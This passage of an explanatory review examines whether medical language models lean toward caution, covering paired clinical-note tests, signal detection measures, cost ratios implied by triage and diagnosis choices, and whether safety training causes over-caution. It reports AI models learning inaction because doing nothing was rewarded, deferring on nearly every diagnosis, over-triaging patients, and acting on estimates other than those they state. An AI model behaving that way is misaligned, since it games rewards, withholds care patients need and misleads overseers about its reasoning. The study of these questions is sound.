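| A program that does nothing | 0% | 100% |

Mantravadi and colleagues describe the gap as a caution bias, with GPT-4o as the exception, but the two kinds of task aren't equally hard. A model only has to leave the record unchanged to pass a task that needs no action, while a task that needs action may require it to find the right value, calculate a dose, supply an exact clinical code and put everything in the required format. A model that made mistakes in these steps could show the same gap without any bias toward caution.

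The results for individual tasks suggest that basic errors are an important cause of failure. All six language models in the study failed all 30 tasks that asked for an average heart rate, which points to a problem with the format or the scoring. GPT-5.5 also failed 60% of the tasks that asked for the patient's latest blood sugar reading. Neither kind of task involves a decision about treatment, so reluctance to treat doesn't explain these failures.

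Other failures could reflect reluctance to act. GPT-5.5 passed only 25% of the tasks on preventing blood clots and 3% of those on repeating an overdue diabetes test. But the paper doesn't separate cases where the model ordered nothing from cases where it placed the wrong order. The breakdown by task is also unreliable in its details, since GPT-5.5's results add up to a pass rate of about 73% for actions, not the reported 77.3%.

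The study offers clearer evidence that training can produce inaction. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a program that did nothing passed 41.7% of the tasks. Mantravadi and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on that version, rewarding it for passing, and within 200 training steps it had stopped completing any task that required action. It had no instruction to be safe, but learned to hold back because doing nothing was often rewarded.

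### How the task affects the direction

When models advise patients, the direction of their errors depends heavily on how ill the patients are. Models often send people with mild complaints to a doctor unnecessarily, and they sometimes send people with less obvious emergencies to one too late. Part of this pattern comes from the urgency scale itself, because errors on the mildest cases can only overstate urgency and errors on the most serious can only understate it. Even random errors therefore move the ratings of both groups toward the middle. As a result, the same model can look overcautious in a study with many mild cases and not cautious enough in one with many emergencies.

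Models don't err in a consistent direction when they assign yes/no labels. Yu and colleagues' models withheld diagnoses from intensive-care patients, while MedJev greatly overestimated the risk of death in patients from the same hospital database. Liu and colleagues' models labeled too many women "HIGH" risk for diabetes. Models may answer yes to a broad question about danger and no to a specific diagnosis that they can't confirm, but these studies can't test that explanation because they used different models and patients.

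The evidence is thinnest for models that act on a patient's record. In Mantravadi and colleagues' study, the best models did better on tasks where the right course was to do nothing, but there were only 45 such tasks, and they were much easier to pass than the others. To measure reluctance, researchers would need to count how often a model finds the right value, applies the right rule and still doesn't place the order.

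## Detecting the bias with paired cases

A model that catches 94% of the errors in a set of clinical notes may be good at spotting errors, or it may flag nearly every note as wrong. A single accuracy score may not distinguish the two. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two small models on deciding when to use a software tool. Their balanced accuracies were almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

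Researchers can separate recognition from a habit of saying yes in two ways. They can use a model's hits and false alarms to calculate measures of discrimination and bias, or they can test the model on pairs of nearly identical cases with opposite correct answers.

### Measuring discrimination and bias

Signal detection theory assumes that each case gives the judge some amount of evidence. Suppose a model checks notes for medical errors, and the evidence is how suspicious a note looks. Across correct notes, the evidence forms a bell curve. Across notes with errors, it forms a bell curve of the same width but further to the right, because these notes look more suspicious on average. The model flags a note as having an error whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed criterion.

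The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures discrimination. The position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the peaks is c, which measures bias.

Both numbers follow from the hit rate (another name for sensitivity) and the false-alarm rate. Put the peak for correct notes at 0, the peak for erroneous notes at d′ and the criterion at k. Let z convert a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

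z(hit rate) = d′ − k

z(false-alarm rate) = −k.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The midpoint lies at d′/2, so the criterion's distance from it is k − d′/2, which works out as

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A d′ of zero means the model can't tell the two kinds of note apart. A c of zero means it misses errors as often as it raises false alarms, and a negative c means it leans toward answering "error".

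Psychologists call a negative c "liberal" because the judge needs little evidence to say yes, but in medicine, a doctor who needed little evidence to send patients to hospital would seem cautious.

Researchers have already used the method on doctors. *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies in which the same 165 British general practitioners judged hypothetical patients about a year apart. Doctors who readily referred patients for one type of cancer also tended to do so for another, but their discrimination in the two studies was uncorrelated.

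### Notes that differ by one sentence

Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 open models on four sets of clinical notes, two in English, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. The models had from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters (their adjustable numbers), and five were medical models. Each note with an error had a corrected version that differed by one sentence.

*MedRECT* (Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa, 2025), the source of the Japanese notes, gives the example of a 26-year-old man who can't judge how well meat is cooked and has mistaken pink things for light blue. The doctor tests his binocular vision in the erroneous note and his color vision in the corrected one.

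The notes came from medical licensing exams. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created the Chinese set and one of the two English sets for *MedErrBench*. They used language models to write two versions of a note from each exam question, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer, and clinicians reviewed the notes. The other English set came from *MEDEC* (2024), in which two doctors detected errors more accurately than the best models of the time.

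Zhang and Beheshti showed the models one note at a time and matched up the verdicts afterward. The models had to quote the suspicious text, explain their reasoning, state their confidence and answer yes or no. Each model judged each set four times, with two prompts and two ways of generating text, for 240 runs in all.

### The Both-Correct Rate

For each pair, the model can get both notes right, flag both as erroneous, accept both as correct, or get both wrong. The Both-Correct Rate is the share of pairs in which it gets both right.

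This rate can't exceed the lower of sensitivity and specificity. Every both-correct pair contains an erroneous note that the model flagged and a correct note that it cleared, so the rate is at most equal to the share of erroneous notes flagged (sensitivity) and the share of correct notes cleared (specificity).

A model that always answers "error" has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so its Both-Correct Rate is zero. But it does well on F1, a popular score that combines precision (the share of flagged notes that really contain an error) with recall (sensitivity again). If half the notes contain errors, its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1, so

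F1 = 2 × (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 + 1) = 2/3.

F1 does not count correct notes that a model rightly marks as error-free. Iwase and colleagues report that always answering "error" would score 0.713 on their Japanese notes, slightly more than half of which contain errors. GPT-5 scored 0.758 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.795, but gpt-oss-120b at its lowest reasoning setting scored 0.704, which is worse than always answering "error".

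In Zhang and Beheshti's results, models that flagged more notes tended to have a higher F1 (a correlation of 0.85) and a lower Both-Correct Rate (−0.49). On three of the four sets, none of the top three models by F1 was among the top three by Both-Correct Rate.

### What "below chance" means

Flipping a coin separately for each note would get both notes right in 25% of pairs. Thirteen of the 15 models had an average Both-Correct Rate below that. The table shows six of the models, with d′ and c calculated from their average sensitivity and specificity.

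| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c | Both-Correct Rate | Right when its two verdicts differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 0.54 | −0.24 | 28.0% | about 80% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 73.5% | 0.55 | +0.35 | 25.7% | about 83% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61.2% | 56.0% | 0.44 | −0.07 | 23.1% | about 80% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 85.2% | 21.0% | 0.24 | −0.93 | 10.2% | about 72% |
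| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 10.9% | −0.02 | −1.22 | 7.1% | about 49% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 0.11 | −1.52 | 4.6% | about 59% |

For Gemma 3-4B, the false-alarm rate is 100% − 7.2% = 92.8%. Since z(94.2%) is 1.57 and z(92.8%) is 1.46, d′ is 0.11 and c is −1.52. The model caught nearly every error because it flagged nearly every note. Qwen 3-32B caught fewer errors but had about five times the d′ and much less bias. UltraMedical 70B discriminated about as well as Qwen but was biased toward answering "no error".

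The last column shows why a Both-Correct Rate below 25% doesn't prove that a model is guessing. Sensitivity is the share of pairs that the model gets right plus the share in which it flags both notes. Specificity is the share it gets right plus the share in which it clears both. The four outcomes add up to 1, so

share right − share reversed = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

For MedGemma 27B, the right-hand side is 17.2%. The model judged both notes correctly in 23.1% of pairs, so it must have reversed about 5.9%. When it gave the two notes different verdicts, it was therefore correct about four times out of five, even though its Both-Correct Rate was lower than a coin flip's. These figures are approximate, partly because some notes had no partner and some Japanese notes belonged to several pairs.

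The two notes in a pair share almost all their text, so a model tends to give both the same verdict. Across all models and sets, the Both-Correct Rate averaged 0.73 times the rate that independent verdicts with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce. Zhang and Beheshti conclude that most of the models can't tell an erroneous note from its clean counterpart. That fits Mistral 7B and Gemma 3-4B. The best models had a weak but real ability to tell the notes apart, though they seldom judged both notes in a pair correctly.

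Zhang and Beheshti also ran one proprietary model, GPT-5 mini, on the *MEDEC* notes. It got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs, compared with 24.3% for the best open model on that set. GPT-5 mini's balanced accuracy of 0.69 implies that it was right in about nine out of ten pairs where it gave the two notes different verdicts. Yet its F1 was 0.66, slightly below the 0.68 that Gemma 3-4B averaged on the same notes, so a hospital choosing between them by F1 would pick Gemma despite its Both-Correct Rate of 5.5%.

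GPT-5 mini dates from August 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Its result suggests that the failures of small open models don't reliably show what current leading models can do. The benchmark notes may also have been in its training data, which would raise its score.

### A bias that changes with the notes

The same model could lean toward "error" on one set of notes and away from it on another. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. Part of that gap is legitimate, because 64% of the Japanese notes and half of the Chinese notes contained errors. But c, which does not depend on how many notes contain errors, also shifted. With the neutral prompt and the most predictable text generation, it was −0.50 in Chinese and −1.32 in Japanese.

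Language may not be the cause. The sets come from different countries' exams and aren't translations of one another. Llama 3.1-70B flagged 50% of the notes in one English set and 78% in the other, a difference almost as large as the one between English and Chinese in *MedErrBench* (78% and 41%). A bias measured on one set of notes may therefore not hold on another.

### Quoting the right sentence but misjudging it

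Most models failed most often by flagging both notes in a pair. Zhang and Beheshti checked which text the models had quoted in those pairs. On the *MEDEC* notes, the quotation from the erroneous note matched the sentence with the error 69% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for a randomly chosen sentence. The match rate was 87% on the other English set, 70% on the Chinese notes and 42% on the Japanese ones.

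In 38% of the failed *MEDEC* pairs, the models quoted the relevant sentence from both notes and called it wrong each time, although it was wrong in only one.

Quoting the altered sentence is weaker evidence of medical understanding than it looks. That sentence usually states a diagnosis, treatment or other conclusion, which is the natural thing to quote from a short exam case. The prompt also required a quotation before a model could answer "error", so a model inclined to give that answer had to quote something. Zhang and Beheshti accept that prominent medical terms may explain some of the matches, and they don't claim that the models understood what they quoted.

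### A prompt that moves the errors around

Half of the runs used a neutral prompt, and half used the "conservative" prompt, which favors "no error" in ambiguous cases. The conservative prompt changed the bias of several larger models a great deal but did little for their discrimination. The table gives the results on the *MEDEC* notes with the most predictable text generation:

| Model | Sensitivity: neutral → conservative prompt | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
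|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 86% → 52% | 73% → 35% | 0.43 → 0.43 | −0.84 → +0.16 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 78% → 26% | 61% → 13% | 0.50 → 0.49 | −0.53 → +0.90 |
| MedGemma 27B | 84% → 19% | 65% → 8% | 0.61 → 0.53 | −0.68 → +1.14 |
| UltraMedical 70B | 64% → 16% | 36% → 5% | 0.72 → 0.65 | 0.00 → +1.33 |

The prompt brought Qwen close to balance but heavily overcorrected Llama and MedGemma. UltraMedical had no bias to correct, and with the new prompt it missed 84% of the errors. Some small models barely changed. Gemma 3-4B, for example, still flagged 89% of the notes, down from 99%. At least 13 of the 15 models had a Both-Correct Rate below 25% under each prompt.

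Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found a similar pattern outside medicine. They gave 13 models different system prompts and measured whether the models refused unsafe requests and answered safe ones. Every model refused more readily when told to prioritize refusing than when told to prioritize answering. The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on how well the models distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones.

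MedGemma's d′ was 0.61 with one prompt and 0.53 with the other, but calculating it from hit and false-alarm rates averaged across the two prompts would give only 0.39. The d′ values in the earlier table use rates averaged over prompts and sets, so they probably understate what some models can do in a single setting.

d′ is also unstable when rates are extreme. With the neutral prompt, Gemma 3-4B flagged 310 of the 311 erroneous *MEDEC* notes and 279 of the 286 correct ones. These rates give a d′ of 0.76, higher than MedGemma's, but three more missed errors would cut it to 0.26. The Both-Correct Rate is less misleading here, because Gemma cleared only 7 correct notes and so can't have got more than 7 pairs right.

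### How much bias is too much

A c of zero is the right target only in special cases. Like the best operating point on an ROC curve, the best c depends on prevalence and on the cost of each kind of mistake. If correct decisions cost nothing, the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) leads to

best c = ln[(correct notes / erroneous notes) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′,

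where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a good model has a d′ of 2 and a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. If half the notes contain errors, the best c is ln(0.1) / 2, or about −1.15. If only 2% contain errors, the best c is ln(4.9) / 2, or about +0.79. The same model should lean toward answering "error" in the first setting and away from it in the second.

A model with a d′ of 0.5 should have a c of about −4.6 in the first setting, which means flagging nearly everything. A strong bias toward flagging can therefore be the best way to use a poor model, though a rule that flags every note would work as well without a model. Yamin and colleagues work in the other direction, inferring a cost ratio from a model's choices.

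### How to audit a model

A hospital or developer can run the same kind of test on triage advice, test orders or risk labels:

1. Decide which answer counts as "yes" (for example, "go to the emergency department"), how common true cases will be in practice, and roughly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Do this before seeing any results.
2. Write pairs of cases in which one medical fact changes the correct answer, such as a dizzy patient with and without new weakness on one side of the body. Ask clinicians to label each case without seeing its partner. Rewrites that change only the patient's tone or gender test something else, because the correct answer should stay the same.
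3. Give the model each case in a separate conversation, with the exact prompt and answer format it will have in use. Repeat each case several times, and count refusals and unusable answers separately.
4. Ask some questions in reverse, such as "Is it safe for this patient to stay at home?" Dong and colleagues used reversed questions on 16 models and found that the apparent reluctance of four of them was mostly a preference for the word "No".
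5. Count all four outcomes for the pairs, and report the reversed pairs alongside the Both-Correct Rate. Then calculate sensitivity, specificity, d′ and c for each prompt. If a rate is 0% or 100%, z is infinite, so add 0.5 to every count first, as *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* did for doctors' referral decisions.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole pairs, since the two cases in a pair aren't independent. With 100 pairs, a Both-Correct Rate of 28% has a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 38%.
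7. Compare the model with rules that always say yes or always say no, using the costs from the first step. If d′ is low, look for a better model or give it better information, because a new threshold will only exchange one kind of error for the other. If d′ is high but c is far from its best value, adjust the threshold.
8. Check the result on real cases before relying on it. Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, found that emergency physicians transferred 37% of patients with minor injuries in a simulation where half of the trauma cases were severe. In practice, where severe injuries were rare, the typical physician transferred about 15 of 579 such patients a year.

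## The cost ratio implied by a model's choices

A test with paired cases can show that a model leans toward "yes", but not why. A model that doubles the true odds of an emergency and has a cost ratio of 10 makes the same decisions as a well-calibrated model with a ratio of 20. The first model's estimates need correcting, but the second model's lean comes entirely from its cost ratio, which is a value judgment that a hospital may or may not share.

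Asking the models for probabilities distinguishes them, because the first starts referring patients at a stated probability of 9.1% and the second at 4.8%. These thresholds correspond to cost ratios of 10 and 20.

Economists call this approach revealed preference, because it infers what someone values from what they choose. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to medical diagnosis. Yamin and colleagues later used it in a study of emergency triage to reexamine the emergencies ChatGPT Health had missed.

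### Asking for the probability and the decision separately

In the triage study, each model read a patient's message, such as one from a 58-year-old former smoker who had passed red urine once, without pain. One query asked for the probability that he needed to be admitted to the emergency room now. Another, in a separate conversation, asked whether he should be admitted now, yes or no. Neither query mentioned the cost of a mistake.

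The queries have to be separate because mentioning consequences can change the estimate. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models for a probability based on the evidence alone, then asked again with the same evidence as part of a decision with stated payoffs. When the models answered without reasoning first, the payoffs shifted their probabilities by about 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation.

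### Fitting the ratio

If a model always followed its threshold, a researcher could find that threshold by looking for the stated probability at which its answers switch from "no" to "yes". Real models are less consistent and may send home a patient at 12% after referring one at 8%. The researchers therefore fit a logit model, a standard statistical tool for noisy choices.

With p as the stated probability, the logit model compares the expected costs of sending a patient home and of referral. It assumes that

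ln(chance of referral / chance of no referral) = [p × C_FN − (1 − p) × C_FP] / β,

where β measures how random the choices are. When β is close to zero, the model almost always picks the cheaper option. When β is very large, it might as well flip a coin. The researchers then find the costs that make the observed decisions most likely.

Suppose the best fit has C_FP / β = 2 and C_FN / β = 20. The right-hand side becomes 22p − 2, so the chance of referral is 29% when p is 5%, 50% when p is 9.1% and 92% when p is 20%. The decision threshold is therefore 9.1%, and the cost ratio is 20/2 = 10.

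A model's choices determine only the ratio of the two costs. If the two costs and β all double, the right-hand side stays the same, and so does every predicted choice. The same choices would fit costs of 20 units for a miss and 2 for a false alarm, or 2,000 and 200. The diagnosis study sets β to 1 and reports only ratios.

### Adding the option to defer

A doctor who is unsure can put off a diagnosis, and the diagnosis study gave models that option too. Its loss function charges C_FP for diagnosing a disease the patient doesn't have, C_FN for ruling out a disease the patient does have, and C_D for deferring, whatever the truth turns out to be. The expected costs are:

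- diagnose the disease: (1 − p) × C_FP
- rule it out: p × C_FN
- defer: C_D

Deferring has the lowest expected cost when p lies between C_D / C_FN and 1 − C_D / C_FP. If a false alarm (C_FP) costs 1, a miss (C_FN) costs 5 and deferral (C_D) costs 0.3, the model should defer whenever p is between 6% and 70%. If deferral costs only 0.01, the range widens to between 0.2% and 99%, so the model should defer for nearly every patient.

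Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four diagnostic questions. The questions about structural heart disease and about diabetes or prediabetes used data from real people. The questions about fever in children and colic in crying infants used cases based on statistical models that a pediatric expert had designed.

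In several combinations of model and disease, the model deferred almost every time, so its implied cost of deferral was close to zero. Yamin and colleagues interpret this as a strong aversion to diagnostic errors, but the wording of the prompt may be a simpler explanation. The researchers asked, "Can you make a decision" about whether the patient was likely to have the condition, and counted "no" as a deferral. A model might answer "no" because a short list of facts isn't enough for a diagnosis, without weighing any costs. The models deferred much less when the researchers added a probability to the prompt, so the near-zero cost isn't a fixed trait.

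Near-constant deferral also makes the ratio of C_FN to C_FP harder to estimate. The estimate comes mainly from choices between diagnosing a disease and ruling it out, and a model that defers for nearly every patient makes few such choices.

### Stated priorities and actual choices

The diagnosis study also asked models for their cost ratios directly, both for the disease in general and for individual patients. All four configurations gave ratios that put more weight on missed disease than their decisions implied.

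The study then measured how well each set of costs explained the decisions. For every patient, the researchers combined the stated probability with a set of costs, worked out the cheapest action and checked whether the model had chosen it. The table shows how often it had, averaged over the four diseases:

| Model | Costs it gave in general | Costs it gave for each patient | Costs fitted to its decisions |
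|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers estimated them from the same decisions they were tested on. Yet in 4 of the 16 combinations of model and disease, the costs that the model gave for each patient explained its decisions better. For Llama on heart disease, the costs it gave matched 68.0% of decisions, while the fitted costs matched 49.5%. This can happen because the fit maximizes the likelihood of the decisions rather than the number of matches, but it is a sign that the fitted costs describe Llama poorly.

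A high score can also be very weak evidence of how a model weighs a miss against a false alarm. The fitted costs matched 98.6% of the decisions that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made about diabetes, while the costs the model stated matched none. This is probably because the model deferred for almost everyone, in which case a rule of always deferring would score just as well.

The gap between the models' stated and implied priorities doesn't show that they misdescribed themselves, because the prompt asked what the relative costs "should be" in a system for supporting clinical decisions. A doctor might sincerely answer that a missed heart condition should count as 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and still act in the clinic as though it were 3 times as bad. Whatever the reason for the gap, hospitals would find a model's stated priorities a poor guide to its decisions.

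### Default priorities in emergency triage

The triage study used Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases but reduced the four levels of urgency to a single question, whether the patient needed the emergency department now. The main analysis excluded 384 cases in which physicians couldn't decide between the emergency department and a visit within 24 to 48 hours, which left 64 emergencies and 512 non-emergencies.

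ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies (31 of 64), with a false-alarm rate of about 10% (roughly 51 of 512 patients). The other models in the comparison, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, caught 94% to 100% with no instructions about priorities. Their false-alarm rates ranged from 12% to 28% (about 61 to 143 patients).

Even the highest of those rates may be acceptable. A model with 143 false alarms sends about 92 more people to hospital unnecessarily than ChatGPT Health did, and catches at least 29 more emergencies. That is an improvement if a missed emergency is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 2% of the population had an emergency, the same rates would give about six times as many extra false alarms for each extra emergency caught, and the break-even ratio would rise to about 19.

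The models' stated probabilities ranked the patients well, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99. Yamin and colleagues therefore suggest that the models differ mostly in where they set the threshold. They fitted cost ratios for six models at three levels of reasoning each, giving the models no instructions about priorities. They used all 1,248 cases, because the method compares a model's decisions with its own probabilities and doesn't need an answer key. The implied priorities favored avoiding missed emergencies, moderately to strongly, and changed with the level of reasoning. A hospital that changes this setting may therefore change the trade-off between misses and false alarms without knowing it.

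Across the default and other prompts, the threshold rule implied by each fitted ratio matched about 80% to 100% of the model's decisions. This is better evidence of consistency than the diagnosis study offers for most of its models. But a rule that always predicted the more common of the two answers would match at least half of the decisions, so 80% is only modest evidence of consistency.

The AUROCs are also based on few distinct patients. The 576 cases are 36 vignettes in 16 variants each, and only four of those vignettes are emergencies. When the researchers used all 1,248 cases and counted the borderline ones as emergencies, the high-reasoning models' AUROCs fell to between 0.88 and 0.94.

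A separate study of psychiatric triage supports the idea that models differ more in threshold than in ranking. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbots on 112 vignettes with four levels of urgency. The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, and 763 of their 786 errors (97.1%) were over-triage. They ranked the cases in a similar order of urgency but drew the lines between levels in different places. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, as expected if their thresholds differ.

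That study didn't ask for probabilities, however, so it can't show whether the more cautious chatbots overestimated the danger or weighed misses more heavily.

### What the threshold can't explain about ChatGPT Health

Yamin and colleagues argue that much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage reflects an implicit preference for avoiding unnecessary referrals. They compared its results with the ROC curve of GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran the product. They acknowledge that ChatGPT Health falls below this curve, meaning it caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate.

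The bell curves of signal detection theory give a rough estimate of this gap. An AUROC of 0.95, the lowest in the comparison, corresponds to a d′ of about 2.33. A model with that d′ and a false-alarm rate of 10% would catch about 85% of emergencies, or 54 of 64. ChatGPT Health caught 31, so its threshold does not explain about 23 of its 33 misses.

If a strict threshold were the only problem, a system that caught 48% of emergencies would have a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%, or 5 out of 512 patients. ChatGPT Health sent about ten times that many to the emergency department unnecessarily. These numbers are approximate, because real ROC curves don't follow bell curves exactly and this one depends on four vignettes. But the gap is large enough to suggest that an implicit preference is the smaller part of the explanation for these cases. The gap is much smaller when the borderline cases count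 as emergencies.

The misses fit a ranking problem. Of the 33 misses, 28 involved the same asthma patient. A system that sends about 51 less urgent patients to hospital but not this man has ranked them in the wrong order, and no single threshold can correct that order.

The misses are also hard to attribute to the underlying model's priorities. GPT-5-mini was among the models whose choices implied a priority on avoiding missed emergencies, yet ChatGPT Health behaved as though it favored avoiding referrals. The product's hidden instructions or the answer format may have caused the difference. ChatGPT Health chose among four letters, including one for a visit within 24 to 48 hours, while the models in the triage study could answer only yes or no.

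The researchers can't settle this, because the version of the product Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its configuration. They also had only the product's decisions, without any stated probabilities. GPT-5-mini with medium or high reasoning agreed with those decisions more often than any other model did, so it is the best available substitute.

### Is the stated probability what the model acts on?

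The method assumes that a model's decisions are based on the probability it gives. If a model starts to refer patients when it gives a risk of 10%, but its decisions are actually based on a risk of 30%, the fit would produce a cost ratio of 9 instead of about 2.3. It would therefore overstate how heavily the model weighs missed emergencies.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) tested this assumption with the same four diseases and model configurations as the diagnosis study. If a model's stated probability contains everything it has worked out about a patient, then also knowing its decision shouldn't help predict whether the patient is ill. In all 16 combinations of model and disease, the decision contained extra information, and recalibrating the probabilities didn't remove it.

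The decision usually added little information. Including it reduced the error in predicting illness by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other three. The second test checked whether a higher stated probability moved decisions in a consistent direction. Only Llama on fever clearly failed, but the evidence for a strict relationship was inconclusive in six other combinations. Passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model acts on the number it gives, because a system that deliberately misreported its estimates could also pass.

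Stronger models seem to be more coherent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models for 16 answers about each case, including probabilities and decisions. One of their three topics was whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. They then checked whether a single hidden number for each case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict all the answers. It predicted them well for the most capable models, and one stated probability provided over 90% of that predictive power.

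This result mostly concerns ranking, though, and a cost ratio depends on the actual numbers. A model that always stated half the odds it acted on would rank patients perfectly and still yield the wrong ratio. Smolin and Wilder tied the scale of their hidden number to the stated probabilities, so their study can't rule this out. The diagnosis study's robustness checks have the same limitation. Random errors that changed the stated probabilities by about 10% moved the typical cost ratio by no more than 2.5%, but a constant distortion wouldn't cancel out as random errors do.

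A weak model may not have a stable cost ratio. Weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt presented the same decision as a bet. The six small models that Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested were even less coherent. When they answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they stated in the same response, given the costs in the prompt. Step-by-step reasoning cut this to 5–8% for three of the models.

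### Combining the ratio with calibration

A model's stated probabilities may be wrong even if it acts on them, and most models in the triage study were poorly calibrated. The fitted ratio describes how a model weighs errors given its own estimates, so it differs from the trade-off patients face, which depends on their real risk.

Suppose a model refers patients when its stated probability of an emergency reaches 50%. The fitted cost ratio is 1, which would suggest that the model weights misses and false alarms equally. If only 20% of the patients it places at 50% actually have an emergency, however, it is referring people at a true risk of 20%. A well-calibrated model would use a 20% threshold only if it weighted a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm.

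The two sources of caution multiply. If a model inflates the odds of an emergency by a factor k and has a fitted cost ratio of r, then

effective cost ratio = k × r.

In this example, the stated odds are 1:1 and the true odds are 1:4, so k is 4, r is 1 and the effective ratio is 4. The model that doubled the odds and had a ratio of 10 has an effective ratio of 20, so its decisions matched those of the calibrated model. When k is below 1, the model understates risk, which can cancel out a heavy weighting of misses.

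The default priorities in the triage study are values of r. A model whose r strongly favors safety could still miss too many emergencies if it underestimated their risk, and a model with a moderate r could send far too many people to hospital if it overestimated the risk.

To estimate k, a hospital needs outcome data from its own patients, especially those near the threshold, because a model's estimates may be too high for low risks and too low for high ones. Vignettes are a poor substitute for this data. In the expanded triage analysis, 448 of the 640 "emergencies" were cases in which physicians weren't sure that the patient needed the emergency department. If a model gave each of those patients a 50% chance of needing it, its estimates would match the physicians' uncertainty but would count as serious underestimates in the analysis.

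## Whether safety training is the cause

An effective cost ratio measures how cautious a model is, but not what made it cautious. The over-alignment hypothesis attributes the caution to safety training, and clinical papers have mostly stated this cause without testing it. Guo and colleagues assert it outright, but they questioned three finished assistants and had no earlier versions to compare them with. *CLINIC* builds the cause into its definition by counting a model as over-aligned if it refuses a harmless question because of an alarming phrase. Gourabathina and colleagues more tentatively offer training for helpfulness and harmlessness as "one explanation" of the triage errors they found, but they don't test it either.

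"Over-alignment" also has a second meaning. Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, use it for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Guo and colleagues distinguish sycophantic models, which they describe as over-aligned to helpfulness or friendliness, from the models they criticize, which they describe as over-aligned to harmlessness. The two tendencies can produce opposite answers. If a patient writes that a mild cough is surely nothing, a sycophantic model agrees and an overcautious one recommends seeing a doctor.

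### From a grader's preference to a model's habit

For safety training to cause conservative bias, four things have to happen:

1. The people or models that grade answers punish a missed danger more than a needless warning, even when the patient's risk is too low to justify it.
2. The reward model, which learns to predict the graders' choices, picks up this preference.
3. Training for high rewards makes cautious words more likely.
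4. The change carries over to triage decisions and clinical predictions.

The mathematics of training shows how a slight preference could become a strong habit. Suppose graders compare two answers to a patient, one recommending a doctor and the other recommending rest. A typical reward model gives each answer a score and assumes that graders choose the cautious one with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the scores. Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, give the standard formula for what ideal training then produces. For these two answers, it implies that

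new odds of the cautious answer = old odds × e^(g/β),

where β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

If graders choose the cautious answer 52.5% of the time, g is about 0.1. With a β of 0.1, which Tran and colleagues used when training for helpfulness, the odds of the cautious answer rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. A model that recommended a doctor to half of such patients before training would recommend one to 73% afterward. Real training doesn't match this calculation exactly. The shift is an error only if those patients didn't need a doctor.

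### Do graders and reward models prefer caution?

Some model graders are stricter about safety than clinicians. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) had models act as health assistants that could book appointments and request prescriptions for simulated patients. A jury of two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored the conversations from 1 to 5. Licensed clinicians scored 75 of the same conversations without seeing the jury's scores. The jury's average was 0.95 points lower than the clinicians' for clinical safety and 0.52 lower for triage, but 0.22 higher for completing the patient's task.

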